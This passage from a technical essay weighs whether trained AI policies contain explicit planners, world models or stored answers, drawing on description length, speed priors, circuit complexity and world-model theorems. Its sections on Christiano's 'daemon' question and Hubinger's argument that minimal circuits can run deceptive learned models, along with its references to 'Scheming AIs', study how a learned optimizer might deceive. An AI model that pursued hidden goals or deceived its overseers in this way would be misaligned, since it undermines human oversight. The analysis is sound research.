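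Hub labeling shortens this table by storing travel times from each junction to a small set of hubs. The sets are chosen so that any two junctions share a hub on a shortest route between them. The program answers a query by adding two stored times. Hub labels for Western Europe take 18.8 GiB, which is still 47 times the length of the map.

Ideal compression would almost eliminate these extra gigabytes, since a short program can derive all the travel times from the map. They matter only for a system that must keep its predictions ready for use. Sharing one set of predictions among its tasks would save such a system a lot of space, although storing the map and computing predictions as needed would save even more.

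One of the route planners in *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* stores 3.11 GiB of data that it uses for every driver preference, such as taking the fastest route, taking the shortest route or avoiding ferries. Each preference adds 0.07 GiB. A hundred preferences would take about 10 GiB, compared with 318 GiB if each had its own copy of the shared data. As in the large maze, nearly all the saving comes from sharing information about the environment.

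### Planners that need large heuristics

The brute-force planner is short but far too slow for most problems. A faster planner usually needs a heuristic, which estimates how far each state is from the goal. The planner uses these estimates to decide which options to try first. If good heuristics are long, a practical planner needs far more than 1,000 bits.

Work on puzzles supports this concern. A pattern database is a look-up table of exact distances for a simplified version of a problem, used as a heuristic for the full problem. Richard Korf used such tables to solve Rubik's Cube in 1997 and conjectured that average search time is inversely proportional to table size. Making a planner ten times faster would then require a table ten times as large. *A Space-Time Tradeoff for Memory-Based Heuristics* reports a large-scale experiment that confirmed a direct relationship between table size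 and search time. In *Korf's Conjecture and the Future of Abstraction-based Heuristics*, Holte examines how this relationship limits the use of such heuristics on larger problems.

If one heuristic of h bits works for every goal, the total length is m + c + h + Ng. If each goal needs its own, the total is m + c + N(h + g). Strasser and colleagues note that pattern databases are specific to one goal or a subset of goals, so the second formula can apply. For 100 goals in the large maze, with heuristics of 100,000 bits, the total would be 2,101,000 bits if all goals share one heuristic and 12,001,000 if each has its own. Both are well below the 200 million bits of the uncompressed tables, but separate heuristics could easily make the planner longer than a policy with compressed tables.

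In the small maze, a planner would save no bits if it needed a separate heuristic for each goal. A perfect heuristic for one goal lists the exact distance from each of the 100 cells, which takes 700 bits at seven bits per distance. The table of arrows for that goal takes only 200 bits and gives the best move directly.

But a good heuristic can be short. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025) uses language models to write heuristics as Python code for particular planning domains, such as stacking blocks. For each domain, it generates a pool of candidates, selects the one that performs best on training problems, and uses it on new problems. With heuristics written by DeepSeek R1, a simple educational planner outperformed commonly used heuristics in Fast Downward, a much more optimized planner, and was competitive with the best heuristics learned from data. A domain defined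 by a few regular rules allows a short world model, and it may allow a short heuristic for the same reason.

Road maps can also support fast planning with little extra storage. Contraction hierarchies add shortcuts to a road map so that a search can skip long stretches of road. According to *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, this method answers queries on the map of Western Europe about 20,000 times faster than the standard algorithm, yet the map and shortcuts together take only about 0.4 GiB. Korf's relationship therefore doesn't hold for all stored data that speeds up search.

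A long heuristic also makes the planner harder to separate from the world model. An estimate of the remaining distance is a prediction about the environment, so by the definition used here it belongs to the world model, even if a programmer would group it with the search code. If many tasks in a trained network shared a large component that guides search, most of its bits could well describe the environment, with only a small part used to compare options.

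## When computation is limited: simplicity priors, speed priors and circuit size

Brute-force planning takes few bits to describe but impractically long to run. A simplicity prior favors policies with short descriptions, whatever their running time. Other priors penalize running time, and if the penalty is large enough, they can favor stored answers over a planner. Even a network that can perform many operations in total may be unable to perform enough of them in sequence to plan this way.

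### Adding running time to length

In the early 1970s, Leonid Levin devised a measure that charges for length and time together. If a program p takes t(p) steps to produce x, then

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| + \log_2 t(p) \,\}$$

In Kt, doubling a program's running time adds only one bit. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe a search procedure that explains why Kt uses the logarithm of running time. In phase i, the procedure runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. A program that needs t steps first finishes around phase |p| + log₂ t. Kt therefore measures, on a logarithmic scale, how long this search takes to find x.

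A speed prior expresses this kind of penalty as a probability. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, postulates that the data no program can produce within t steps should have a total probability of at most about 1/t. A coin-tossing procedure satisfies this postulate. The machine starts with an allowance of one step. Whenever it has used up its allowance, it tosses a coin, doubling the allowance on heads and stopping for good on tails. When the program needs a new bit, the machine tosses the coin to choose it and halves the allowance.

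A program of l bits that runs for t steps needs l tosses to come out right for its bits, another l to make up for the halvings, and log₂ t more to reach t steps. Its weight is therefore about

$$2^{-2l} / t$$

Filan and colleagues prove that this is correct up to a constant factor. They also propose a variant with weight 2^(−l)/t, which matches Kt exactly. Schmidhuber's speed prior therefore penalizes length twice as heavily as the variant does, but penalizes time equally.

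Under both priors, if one program produces a growing sequence of data in f(n) steps, programs whose running time grows faster than f(n) eventually contribute almost nothing. But this result doesn't eliminate a planner that takes 400 times as long as a look-up on every move, because the planner's running time grows at the same rate as the look-up's.

A measure called KT penalizes running time much more heavily, by adding the running time itself instead of its logarithm. Allender, Koucký and colleagues define it in *The Pervasive Reach of Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity in Computational Complexity Theory* for programs that return any one requested bit of x. That suits a policy, which has to supply one action at a time.

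### The small maze under different charges

A search of the small maze takes about 400 operations, since it checks up to four directions from each of 100 cells. Looking up an arrow takes about one. For 100 goals, the shared map and planner take 1,880 bits and the tables take 20,000, which gives these totals:

| Charge | Map and planner | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 1,880 | 20,000 |
| Length plus log of time (Kt) | 1,889 | 20,000 |
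| Twice the length plus log of time (Schmidhuber) | 3,769 | 40,000 |
| Length plus time (KT) | 2,280 | 20,001 |
| Length plus 45 bits per operation | 19,880 | 20,045 |
| Length plus 50 bits per operation | 21,880 | 20,050 |

Under Kt, the planner's search adds a penalty of nine bits. A penalty linear in the number of operations makes the planner lose to the tables only above about 45 bits per operation, which seems very high if the penalty covers a single decision. If it covers every decision the policy makes, the threshold is much lower, at about 0.045 bits per operation for 1,000 decisions. The Kt penalty stays at nine bits however many decisions there are, because the planner still does 400 times as much work as the tables.

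In the large maze, a full search takes about four million operations. Kt adds 22 bits for it, compared with a saving of 198 million bits. With a linear penalty on one decision, the break-even point is again about 50 bits per operation, because the tables and the search both grow in proportion to the number of cells. But each additional goal raises the break-even point by about half a bit per operation, because it adds two bits of arrows per cell without making a search any longer.

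A limit on depth, by contrast, fixes the number of rounds a network has to produce its move, though each round can involve many operations in parallel. The usual search spreads outward from the goal by one move per round, and some ten-by-ten mazes have routes of 99 moves. With a limit of 20 rounds, the search cannot find the longer routes, however few bits are needed to describe it.

A wider network can get around this by computing the distances between all pairs of cells at once. In each round it joins pairs of shorter routes at every possible midpoint, which doubles the maximum route length it can handle, so seven rounds cover routes of up to 128 moves. But each round takes about a million additions, so the whole computation takes about seven million operations instead of 400, which would rule it out under KT. The distances also never change, so training could store them in 34,650 bits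 instead.

Knowing that a prior is a "speed prior" is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy will contain search, because the effect depends on how computation is limited. A logarithmic penalty on computation barely weakens the case for a planner, a steep linear penalty can outweigh it, and a depth limit may rule out one search algorithm while allowing another that uses far more total computation.

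### Training within a fixed budget

Ivan Vendrov argued in 2022 that the compression argument seems plausible because of how humans write programs. Programmers' time is expensive, so they look for the shortest program that solves a problem, and that program is often an explicit search. But a short program can be too slow to use, as with a routine that sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order, which may well be the shortest sorting routine.

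In Vendrov's illustration, gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a parallel computation to find the best approximate solution within fixed limits: at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. If the learned computation ran a search, it would use computation and memory that could have gone into a better direct policy. Vendrov doubts that gradient descent favors short descriptions strongly enough to compensate, so the result might be a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

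Vendrov uses "search" to mean comparing candidates, so a thermostat, which compares the current temperature with a desired one, doesn't count. Even if Vendrov is right about search, trained networks could still contain other goal-directed machinery, such as controllers that work like a thermostat. The coordinate-following robot is a controller of this kind, and it has a represented objective.

Vendrov also allows for some cases where training might select for search:

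- In domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, there may be no shortcuts that beat search. A preference for simplicity could then be decisive.
- Evolution had to fit its designs into a genome, which is a severe limit on length. Future training methods might have a similar bottleneck, for example if many distant computers had to exchange updates over slow connections.

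How much the fixed budget counts against search depends on which resource runs out. Vendrov's illustrative network can do five billion operations per decision, and 400 would be enough to search the small maze. Leaving operations unused saves nothing, because a feedforward network does the same amount of computation on every input. The seven-round method would also fit, with memory to spare. In the large maze, however, a search that spreads one move at a time could need hundreds of thousands of rounds, and the network has only 50 serial steps. The budget is therefore a cap, and a planner that fits under it isn't penalized further for time, although it still competes with other computations for weights.

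Wentworth published his essay on general-purpose search on August 15, 2022. The next day, Vendrov added a note pointing to its arguments about general methods for finding shortcuts and about dividing problems into smaller ones. Both let search use less computation than blind enumeration. They are compatible with some of Vendrov's argument, because a procedure that works mostly on subproblems and abstractions may evaluate few complete plans. Another commenter replied with a version of Wentworth's point that more of the possible networks implement simple policies than complex ones. That reply is about a network's behavior, which could come from search or from something else.

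### Loops need repeated layers

A search routine is short largely because it loops, so a few lines of code can expand as many cells as necessary. A recurrent network can loop too, because it feeds its output back through the same weights. An ordinary feedforward network uses each weight once per input, so it needs separate weights for every round of the loop.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, fall in between. They apply the same weights to every token of a text in parallel. But within one pass, a result cannot go back through the layer that produced it, so each further step has to happen in a later layer.

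Suppose that in the small maze each round of search needs its own copy of the 1,000-bit planner, while the map and the list of goals still need only one copy. A network with L rounds then takes 880 + 1,000L bits, which is less than the 20,000 bits of tables for up to 19 rounds. That limit is just above the 18 moves that a trip between opposite corners takes even with no inner walls. A single round surely needs fewer bits than the full planner, and at 200 bits per round the limit rises to 95 rounds. A recurrent network reuses one copy of the planner, so it takes 1,880 bits for any number of rounds.

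This also affects what a network can share. Many networks pass information forward from layer to layer, so an early layer can supply the map once and later layers can read it. The search step is an operation on that information, and a network without recurrence has to store a separate copy of the operation everywhere it uses it. In a feedforward network, sharing a planner therefore saves fewer weights than sharing a world model, even if the planner's code is short.

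Training makes repetition even harder. Gradient descent updates each layer's weights according to their local effect on the result and doesn't copy useful steps from one layer to the next, so each layer has to learn its part of the loop separately. But researchers have since found trained transformers that carry out steps of an optimization algorithm within a single pass. A language model also has a loop outside its layers, because each token it generates becomes part of its input. A long chain of reasoning can therefore use the same weights thousands of times.

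### What simplicity bias measures

The disagreement over whether training favors short programs is partly about what "simple" means. In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes the length of the code needed to write a network's algorithm in a language such as Python from the number of parameters the network uses to encode it. These can differ greatly when an algorithm repeats a loop. For example, a search routine might take a few lines of Python but many layers of weights.

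Carlsmith finds limited capacity the most compelling reason to expect simplicity. Limited capacity directly favors algorithms with fewer parameters, and it favors shorter code only to the extent that shorter code goes with fewer parameters.

Experiments also provide evidence of a bias toward simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so a string of 128 answers completely describes the function a network computes. They measured each string's complexity with a standard compression method. Networks with random weights produced simple strings far more often than complex ones, and when the researchers weakened this bias by changing the initial weights, trained networks generalized less well.

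This result is about the simplicity of a network's answers, so two networks that give identical answers receive the same score even if one searches for them and the other looks them up. The compression method also detects only repeated patterns, which makes it a much weaker test than Kolmogorov complexity. All 100 tables for the small maze follow from 1,880 bits of map, planner and goals, but the method would probably miss most of that structure. The evidence therefore supports a bias toward simple behavior, but leaves open whether training favors a planner over an amortized policy that behaves the same way.

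Whichever measure is right, the compression argument seems fairly safe in claiming that adding an objective takes little once a network has a world model. Carlsmith discusses a toy analysis by Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 paper on learned optimization. It adds up the complexity of a world model, an optimization procedure and a goal, much like the sum m + c + g for the mazes. Suppose the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals. Fifty bits are then enough to point to any one of them. At one parameter per bit, that is about one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion parameters. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely much on the picture of a goal as a pointer, but on these numbers, pressure for simplicity would have little effect on whether a network represents an objective or which one it represents.

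### Whether the smallest circuit can contain an optimizer

If short programs are prone to contain dangerous optimizers, a preference for efficient computation might be safer. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can contain what he calls a daemon, a part that pursues its own goal and solves the problem only because doing so serves that goal. A Boolean circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates and has no loops, so its size reflects both the information it stores and the work it does.

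Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit for a task cannot contain a daemon. If a daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict well. This would save gates and remove the possibility that the daemon later decides otherwise. The intuition is difficult to prove, because "daemon" has no precise definition and because the circuit might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could find and remove the unnecessary part.

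The argument also applies to only some optimizers. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai pointed out that a minimal circuit might pursue useful subgoals directly, much as humans evolved to want tasty food instead of reasoning from the goal of having descendants. Skipping that reasoning makes the circuit smaller, but it would keep pursuing the subgoals even when they no longer served the original purpose. Christiano agreed and limited the intuition to systems that solve the problem as a means to something else, such as their own survival.

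Some problems require an agent, so even the smallest circuit that solves them would run a goal-directed process. One commenter imagined a circuit that must predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. Another described a circuit that simulates any program it is given, including one that simulates a person. Christiano replied that a theorem would have to assume a "generic" problem and exclude cases like these.

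*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that they can be, because the smallest circuit for a task may work by learning. The fastest way to solve a set of tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data" may be to search for a good model using the data provided and then run that model. Suppose that on one of the tasks, this search finds a model that behaves deceptively. If all the tasks are combined into one, the smallest circuit for the combined task must perform the same search, so it will find and run the deceptive model too. The pressure for efficiency applies to the search as a whole, and the model it finds may be far from the most efficient one.

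The main objection in the comments was that a circuit could store the finished policies and leave out the learning. In a predictable environment, it needs only the actions along the best path, and a series of tests could select the right policy for each task. Hubinger replied that stored answers take more space as tasks multiply, whereas a learning algorithm can stay the same size. For example, he expected a method like gradient descent to beat a table of stored answers at finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. The critic agreed that a table would fail on an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected good direct heuristics to be faster than learning.

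Another commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use the assumption that the circuit searches. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. Asking whether such a set exists is therefore equivalent to asking whether such a single task exists, so the answer depends on whether there is such a set. Christiano later called the argument a reasonably convincing negative answer, but suggested that the search for small circuits might still be safe if any learning inside the circuit followed the same rule.

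For the small maze, a planner has no clear advantage in circuit size. By a rough count, a circuit that spreads outward from the goal needs about 200 gates per round for up to 99 rounds, or about 20,000 in total. A circuit that selects an entry from the stored tables needs tens of thousands at most, so the planner's ten-to-one advantage in length disappears. In Hubinger's tasks, by contrast, the circuit receives the training data when it runs, and no table can hold an answer for every possible dataset. Vendrov's randomly generated mazes have the same feature. When resources are limited, search seems most likely to be favored if a large part of the problem is new each time.

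### Short policies with no small circuit

Computational complexity theory can make some of these comparisons exact. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs decision processes whose model is easy to compute but whose optimal policy is not.

One of them uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. The formula consists of clauses that each list three conditions on yes-or-no variables, and it is true when at least one condition in every clause is satisfied. In the decision process, the state contains the formula, the current settings of the variables and a step counter. At the first step, the agent can give up and collect a reward of 0.5. Otherwise it sets the n variables one at a time, and receives 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it isn't. Continuing is the best first move exactly when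 the formula has a solution.

The model of this process is simple because an action changes one variable and a circuit can compute the reward by checking all the clauses in parallel. Feng and Zhong prove that the transitions and rewards belong to AC⁰, the class of functions that fixed-depth circuits can compute with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with input size. But the optimal policy and value function are NP-complete, meaning they are as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. The same construction works for any NP-complete problem.

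In another process, the state contains a Boolean circuit whose gates have unknown values. The agent picks a gate at each step, and the environment fills in its value if the inputs are available. The agent earns a reward if the final output is 1. Acting well is easy because the agent only has to work through the gates in order. Predicting whether it will earn the reward requires evaluating the whole circuit, which is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest polynomial-time problems to speed up by working in parallel. The model and the optimal policy are in AC⁰, while the value function almost certainly is not.

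These results apply to neural networks too. Feng and Zhong consider feedforward networks with a fixed number of layers, polynomially many units and limited numerical precision. Such networks can represent the model in both processes, but they cannot represent the optimal policy of the 3-SAT process if TC⁰ ≠ NP, or the value function of the circuit process if TC⁰ ≠ P. TC⁰ is AC⁰ plus gates that take a majority vote. Most researchers believe both assumptions, and no one had refuted either by early December 2026.

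Earlier work had compared only models and value functions. Dong and colleagues (2020) built a process with two actions whose state is a single number between 0 and 1. A few straight-line segments describe its transitions, but its optimal value function needs exponentially many. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) measures complexity by circuit size instead of the number of segments. In its simplest example, the state is a row of n bits, each action flips two of them, and the agent is rewarded when all are zero. The agent can succeed only if it starts with an even number of ones. Fixed-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot compute whether that number is even, so they cannot compute the optimal value function either. The limit on these circuits was proved in the 1980s, so the result does not depend on an unproved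 assumption.

But an agent can play this game perfectly without computing whether it will win. It can repeatedly flip the first two ones it finds. A small circuit can therefore implement an optimal policy even though it cannot compute the value function. A planner that scored its moves by their exact value would compute far more than the task requires.

The 3-SAT process shows how a policy can have a short description but no small circuit. A program that tries every setting of the variables has the same length for every formula, but with n variables it may need about 2ⁿ attempts. For 100 variables, Kt adds about 100 bits for this running time, whereas KT adds about 10³⁰. Allender and colleagues recount work from 2002 that explains this difference. KT agrees with the size of the smallest circuit to within a polynomial. Kt agrees roughly with the size of the smallest circuit that can also use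 an oracle to get instant answers to questions that would take an ordinary computer exponential time. A low Kt therefore doesn't guarantee a small circuit without the oracle.

In this process, a small network can store the model exactly, but it cannot contain an exact planner or an exact amortized policy. Any network that always picks the best first move computes the same function, whether it searches or learned the answers in training, and the theorem shows that networks of this kind cannot compute that function. Adding layers would probably not be enough, since most researchers also believe that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-size circuits of any depth. The network would have to make mistakes or use far more computation.

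The hardness depends on the formula being part of the state. If the formula never changed, one bit would be enough to store the best first move, and the settings that follow would take at most n more. An office robot in a fixed building has this easier problem, as does a policy for the large maze. The theorems also concern exact answers in the worst case, so a network might do well on the formulas it usually receives.

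Experiments on simulated robots support the same conclusion, though they test a weaker claim. Zhu and colleagues trained agents in five environments from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and then fitted small networks to the transitions, rewards and value function. The value function had the largest errors. Feng and Zhong added the policy in four environments and varied the size of the networks and the amount of data. In every case, the value function was hardest to fit, the policy was second, and the transitions and rewards were easiest. However, the "optimal" policy in these tests came from a trained neural network, so a network of moderate size could represent it. The experiments show that policies are somewhat harder to fit than models, but they don't confirm that useful policies exceed the capacity of small networks.

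### Paying for search during training

Chess shows a sharp trade-off between program length and computation. The rules and an exhaustive search fit into a few kilobytes of code and define perfect play, but the search would never finish. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) instead trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would rate each move, using about 15 billion ratings from 10 million games. The network rates the legal moves and plays the best one, without looking ahead through sequences of moves. It reached a rating of 2895 against human players in fast games on Lichess.

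Stockfish took about 50 milliseconds to produce each rating, which adds up to some 24 years of computing time before the network played any games. At two bytes per parameter, the network takes up about half a gigabyte, which is a very long description for a chess-playing program. The network is still close to a planner of depth one, but the predictions it compares are amortized.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) had already estimated how much computation during play can be replaced by computation in training. For players of the board game Hex modeled on AlphaZero, ten times as much training computation could maintain the same performance with about a fifteenth of the computation during play. Suppose training takes T operations and all later play takes S. Multiplying T by ten adds 9T and dividing S by 15 saves about 0.93S, so the trade reduces the total only if S is more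 than about ten times T. A heavily used system therefore has more reason to amortize than one that makes a few difficult decisions, at least if the rate for Hex carries over.

Later systems have returned to using more computation at run time. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz et al., 2024) showed that adding search to a transformer trained on board games improved its chess. Since 2024, developers have also trained language models to write long chains of reasoning before answering, which gives a network with a fixed number of layers many more sequential steps.

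## What general competence proves about a policy's contents

A preference for short or fast policies only makes some contents more likely than others. A policy's abilities can be stronger evidence, because some abilities require information about the environment. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that agents could behave intelligently by responding directly to the world, without representing it internally. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on this idea. If an agent can handle a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal how its environment responds to its actions.

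### Reading a map from the robot's first move

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always knows what state it is in and doesn't choose its actions at random. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach room 12, then drive east", or a set of alternative sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, on every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

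Suppose someone wants to know whether the office robot can get through the door from room 12 to room 13, but can only give the robot goals and watch its first move. They could offer this choice:

- Drive north first. Later, go to room 12, drive east, and fail to arrive in room 13.
- Drive south first. Later, go to room 12, drive east, and arrive in room 13.

If the door is locked, only the northern option is possible, so any robot with a failure rate below one has to start by driving north. If the door is open and the wheels never slip, it has to start by driving south.

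If the wheels sometimes slip, driving east succeeds with probability p. The goal now requires N attempts, with a return to room 12 after each. The northern option allows at most k successes, and the southern option requires more than k. As the questioner raises k from zero to N, the northern option becomes easier, and an optimal robot switches to it when k reaches the median number of successes, which is about pN. Dividing that k by N gives an estimate of p. With p = 0.5 and 50 attempts, the robot switches at k = 25, so the estimate is exactly 0.5.

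A less reliable robot may switch too early or too late, but only where the two options have fairly similar chances of success. Elsewhere, the wrong choice would push its success rate below the guaranteed level. The questioner recovers the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every room, direction and possible next room.

### The size of the error

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the first move adds one, so N attempts give a depth of 2N + 1. In terms of depth, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies

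$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For p = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is the square root of 0.5/100, or about 0.07. The bound covers every failure rate, so it is loose for a perfect robot, whose switching point is within one attempt of pN. With 50 attempts, the error is at most 0.02.

Greater depth can offset a high failure rate. If the robot achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the bound at n = 101 rises to 0.22, but at n = 1,001 it is back down to 0.07. So an agent that usually fails at very long goals must still encode accurate probabilities, as long as it does not fail too much more often than the best possible agent.

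Rare events are an exception. If the wheels jam once in a thousand moves, the bound for a perfect robot at n = 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability of a jam, so the robot can act as though its wheels never jam. The bound is zero when a move always works or never works, so the method recovers the map of a maze with solid walls exactly.

### One-step goals and an experiment

Richens and colleagues also prove that goals about the next state provide no such information. A robot with only these goals needs to know which move is most likely to succeed. It will make the same choice whether the two best moves work 90 and 60 percent of the time or 20 and 10 percent, so its choices rank the moves but don't limit any individual probability.

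To test the method, they generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, in which most transitions were impossible. They trained agents on records of random moves, using longer records to produce more competent agents. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low. It fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 4 percent. Good average performance may therefore be enough for the method to work in practice, at least in an environment this small.

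### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The failure rate must now be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two options always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. Below that limit, the questioner looks for the point at which the agent starts to favor the northern option, and the error after N attempts is at most

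$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but the constants are worse. With p = 0.5, 50 attempts and δ = 0, the bound is 0.11 instead of 0.07.

The same bound holds when the agent cannot fully observe its state. Suppose the robot's sensors are broken and every room looks the same to it. It can still do as well as possible on the goals in the proof, because after the first move it can wander and will eventually have driven east from room 12 as many times as the goal requires. It needs knowledge only for the first move, when it has to judge whether more than k successes are likely.

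The theorem shows little about skill. The goals in the proof test whether an agent can compare two probabilities, and an agent can pass without being able to find its way anywhere. Cifuentes also notes that the result depends on goals that refer to the true state. A robot can be optimal without knowing anything about the building it is in if every room looks the same and the goals mention only what the robot observes. A penalty for slowness might also make the result false, since wandering would no longer be optimal.

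The goals in the original proof are also very long. With 50 attempts, each goal has to list every possible order of successes and failures, or about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) alternatives. Cifuentes replaces them with goals that have only two alternatives, such as one success or three failures in a row. If the robot prefers three failures to one success, p is at most 0.318. If it prefers one success to four failures, p is at least 0.276. For agents that do not choose at random and have a failure rate below one half, this method's error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than 1/√n.

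### Changes to the environment itself

All these goals take place in a fixed environment. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning one that includes which variables affect which others.

Suppose a red lamp lights up whenever a door is locked. While the building stays the same, a robot can reach any room knowing only that the lamp is lit when the door is locked. But if an electrician disconnects the lamp, a robot that treats the lamp as the cause of the locking will expect the door to open. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in the same environment.

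### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is the best-known earlier attempt to prove that a successful agent needs a model. In the paper, a regulator observes the state of a system and chooses a response, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The regulator's task is to minimize the outcome's entropy, which means making the outcome as predictable as possible.

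For example, a regulator might observe the weather and set a heating valve, with room temperature as the outcome. Suppose that in frost it varied between two settings that led to different temperatures. It could make the temperature more predictable by always choosing the setting whose temperature is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single temperature for each kind of weather. If several settings would give that temperature, switching among them at random is unnecessary, so the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed setting for each kind of weather.

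Conant and Ashby use "model" in a very weak sense when they count this fixed rule as a model of the system. Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator would qualify even if it only copied its input to its output. Richens and colleagues observe that one that gives the same response to every state would qualify too. The original proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly.

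Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) removes that last assumption. The regulator might now see only a forecast, and chance can also affect the temperature. This makes it harder to minimize entropy, because responses that give a predictable temperature after each forecast can still give a wide range of temperatures overall. Harwood proves that choosing at random between two responses never gives lower entropy than always using the better of the two. The simplest optimal regulator therefore gives one response to each forecast, and the same response to forecasts that imply the same probabilities for the weather.

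Such a regulator behaves as if it first worked out those probabilities and then acted on them. Harwood states that the result describes the regulator's inputs and outputs and doesn't reveal its internal structure. In the comments, a critic objected that an ordinary thermostat regulates temperature without modeling anything, and that low entropy means the temperature is steady, not that it is right. Harwood replied that the setup is a toy model and that narrowing the range of outcomes is often necessary for reaching a goal, though not sufficient.

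Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that research on artificial life has produced many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They arrive at a similar intuition by asking how an observer can interpret an agent that succeeds at a regulation task. The 2025 world-model theorem is much more demanding than any of these results, because the questioner has to recover the actual transition probabilities.

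### How much of the policy's length is the map

The world-model theorem has a consequence for description length. The same short program recovers the transition function from any sufficiently competent policy, so a description of the policy is also a description of the environment. In a maze with solid walls, the recovered map M is exact, and every such policy π satisfies

$$K(\pi) \ge K(M) - c$$

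where c covers the length of the recovery program and a few details such as the number of cells. If no short program can reproduce the walls of the million-cell maze, every competent policy for it must take nearly two million bits, whether or not it searches.

In the other direction, the shortest optimal policy is at most a constant number of bits longer than the map, because brute-force planning still works when the planner must track which steps of a goal it has completed. The theorem implies that a generally competent policy must contain the map's information, but it doesn't imply that the extra bits must be a planner.

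The theorem also doesn't show that a policy stores its map only once, reuses its knowledge, or keeps that knowledge in a separate part. A robot with a separate map for each destination can make the same moves as a robot with one shared map, so the questioner would recover the same transition function from both. The questioner could also recover it from a look-up table that gave the right move in every situation.

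Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. They also point out that the method can miss knowledge. A robot might have a perfect floor plan but fail at most goals because its search routine has a bug. Its choices would then reveal little about the floor plan, even though someone could find it by examining the robot's memory.

### Why behavior alone cannot establish search

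For any policy that searches, someone could record in a table the actions it takes for a finite set of goals and all histories up to some fixed length. The table would then produce the same behavior in these situations without searching. Any statement about this behavior that is true of the searching policy is also true of the table, so no such statement can imply that a policy searches.

Behavior cannot rule out search either. A programmer could take a table of stored actions and add a routine that scores every possible action by whether it matches the stored one, then picks the highest-scoring action. The new program would search, though needlessly, and would behave exactly as the table did.

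A theorem can show that a policy encodes a world model because that information is in how the policy's outputs depend on its inputs, so every policy with the same behavior encodes it too. Search is one way to compute those outputs, and another policy can compute the same outputs without searching.

Limits on size and time could change this, because they can exclude some of the policies that behave alike. For the office robot, one step of a goal can specify any set of the 400 combinations of room and move. That makes 2⁴⁰⁰ one-step goals, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no physical table could have an entry for each. A robot that handled all of them would have to compute at least some of its answers.

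However, the goals in the proof are few enough to store in a table. The office has 40,000 combinations of starting room, move and next room. With 50 attempts, there are 51 values of k for each combination, which makes about two million goals. One bit per goal can record which of the two first moves to make, so the table takes about 255 kilobytes. A robot could look up its first move and then wander at random, and it would do as well as possible on every goal in the table without searching.

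Even a much larger set of goals would rule out only lookup tables. To prove that a policy searches, a theorem would have to show that every program that performs well enough within set limits on length and running time contains a search. This would require a definition of search that applies to code or network weights, and a proof that no other method within those limits performs well enough. Feng and Zhong's results on small networks use limits of this kind, but the functions they rule out can't be computed by any network within the limits, whether or not it searches.

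### Modeling and planning in one loop

The agent structure problem is about internal parts, so Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* explicitly does not count the good regulator theorem as a solution. The 2025 theorem would not count either, for the same reason. It also assumes an environment with no hidden state, which another of Wentworth's conditions rules out. Cifuentes's extension allows hidden states but is still a result about behavior.

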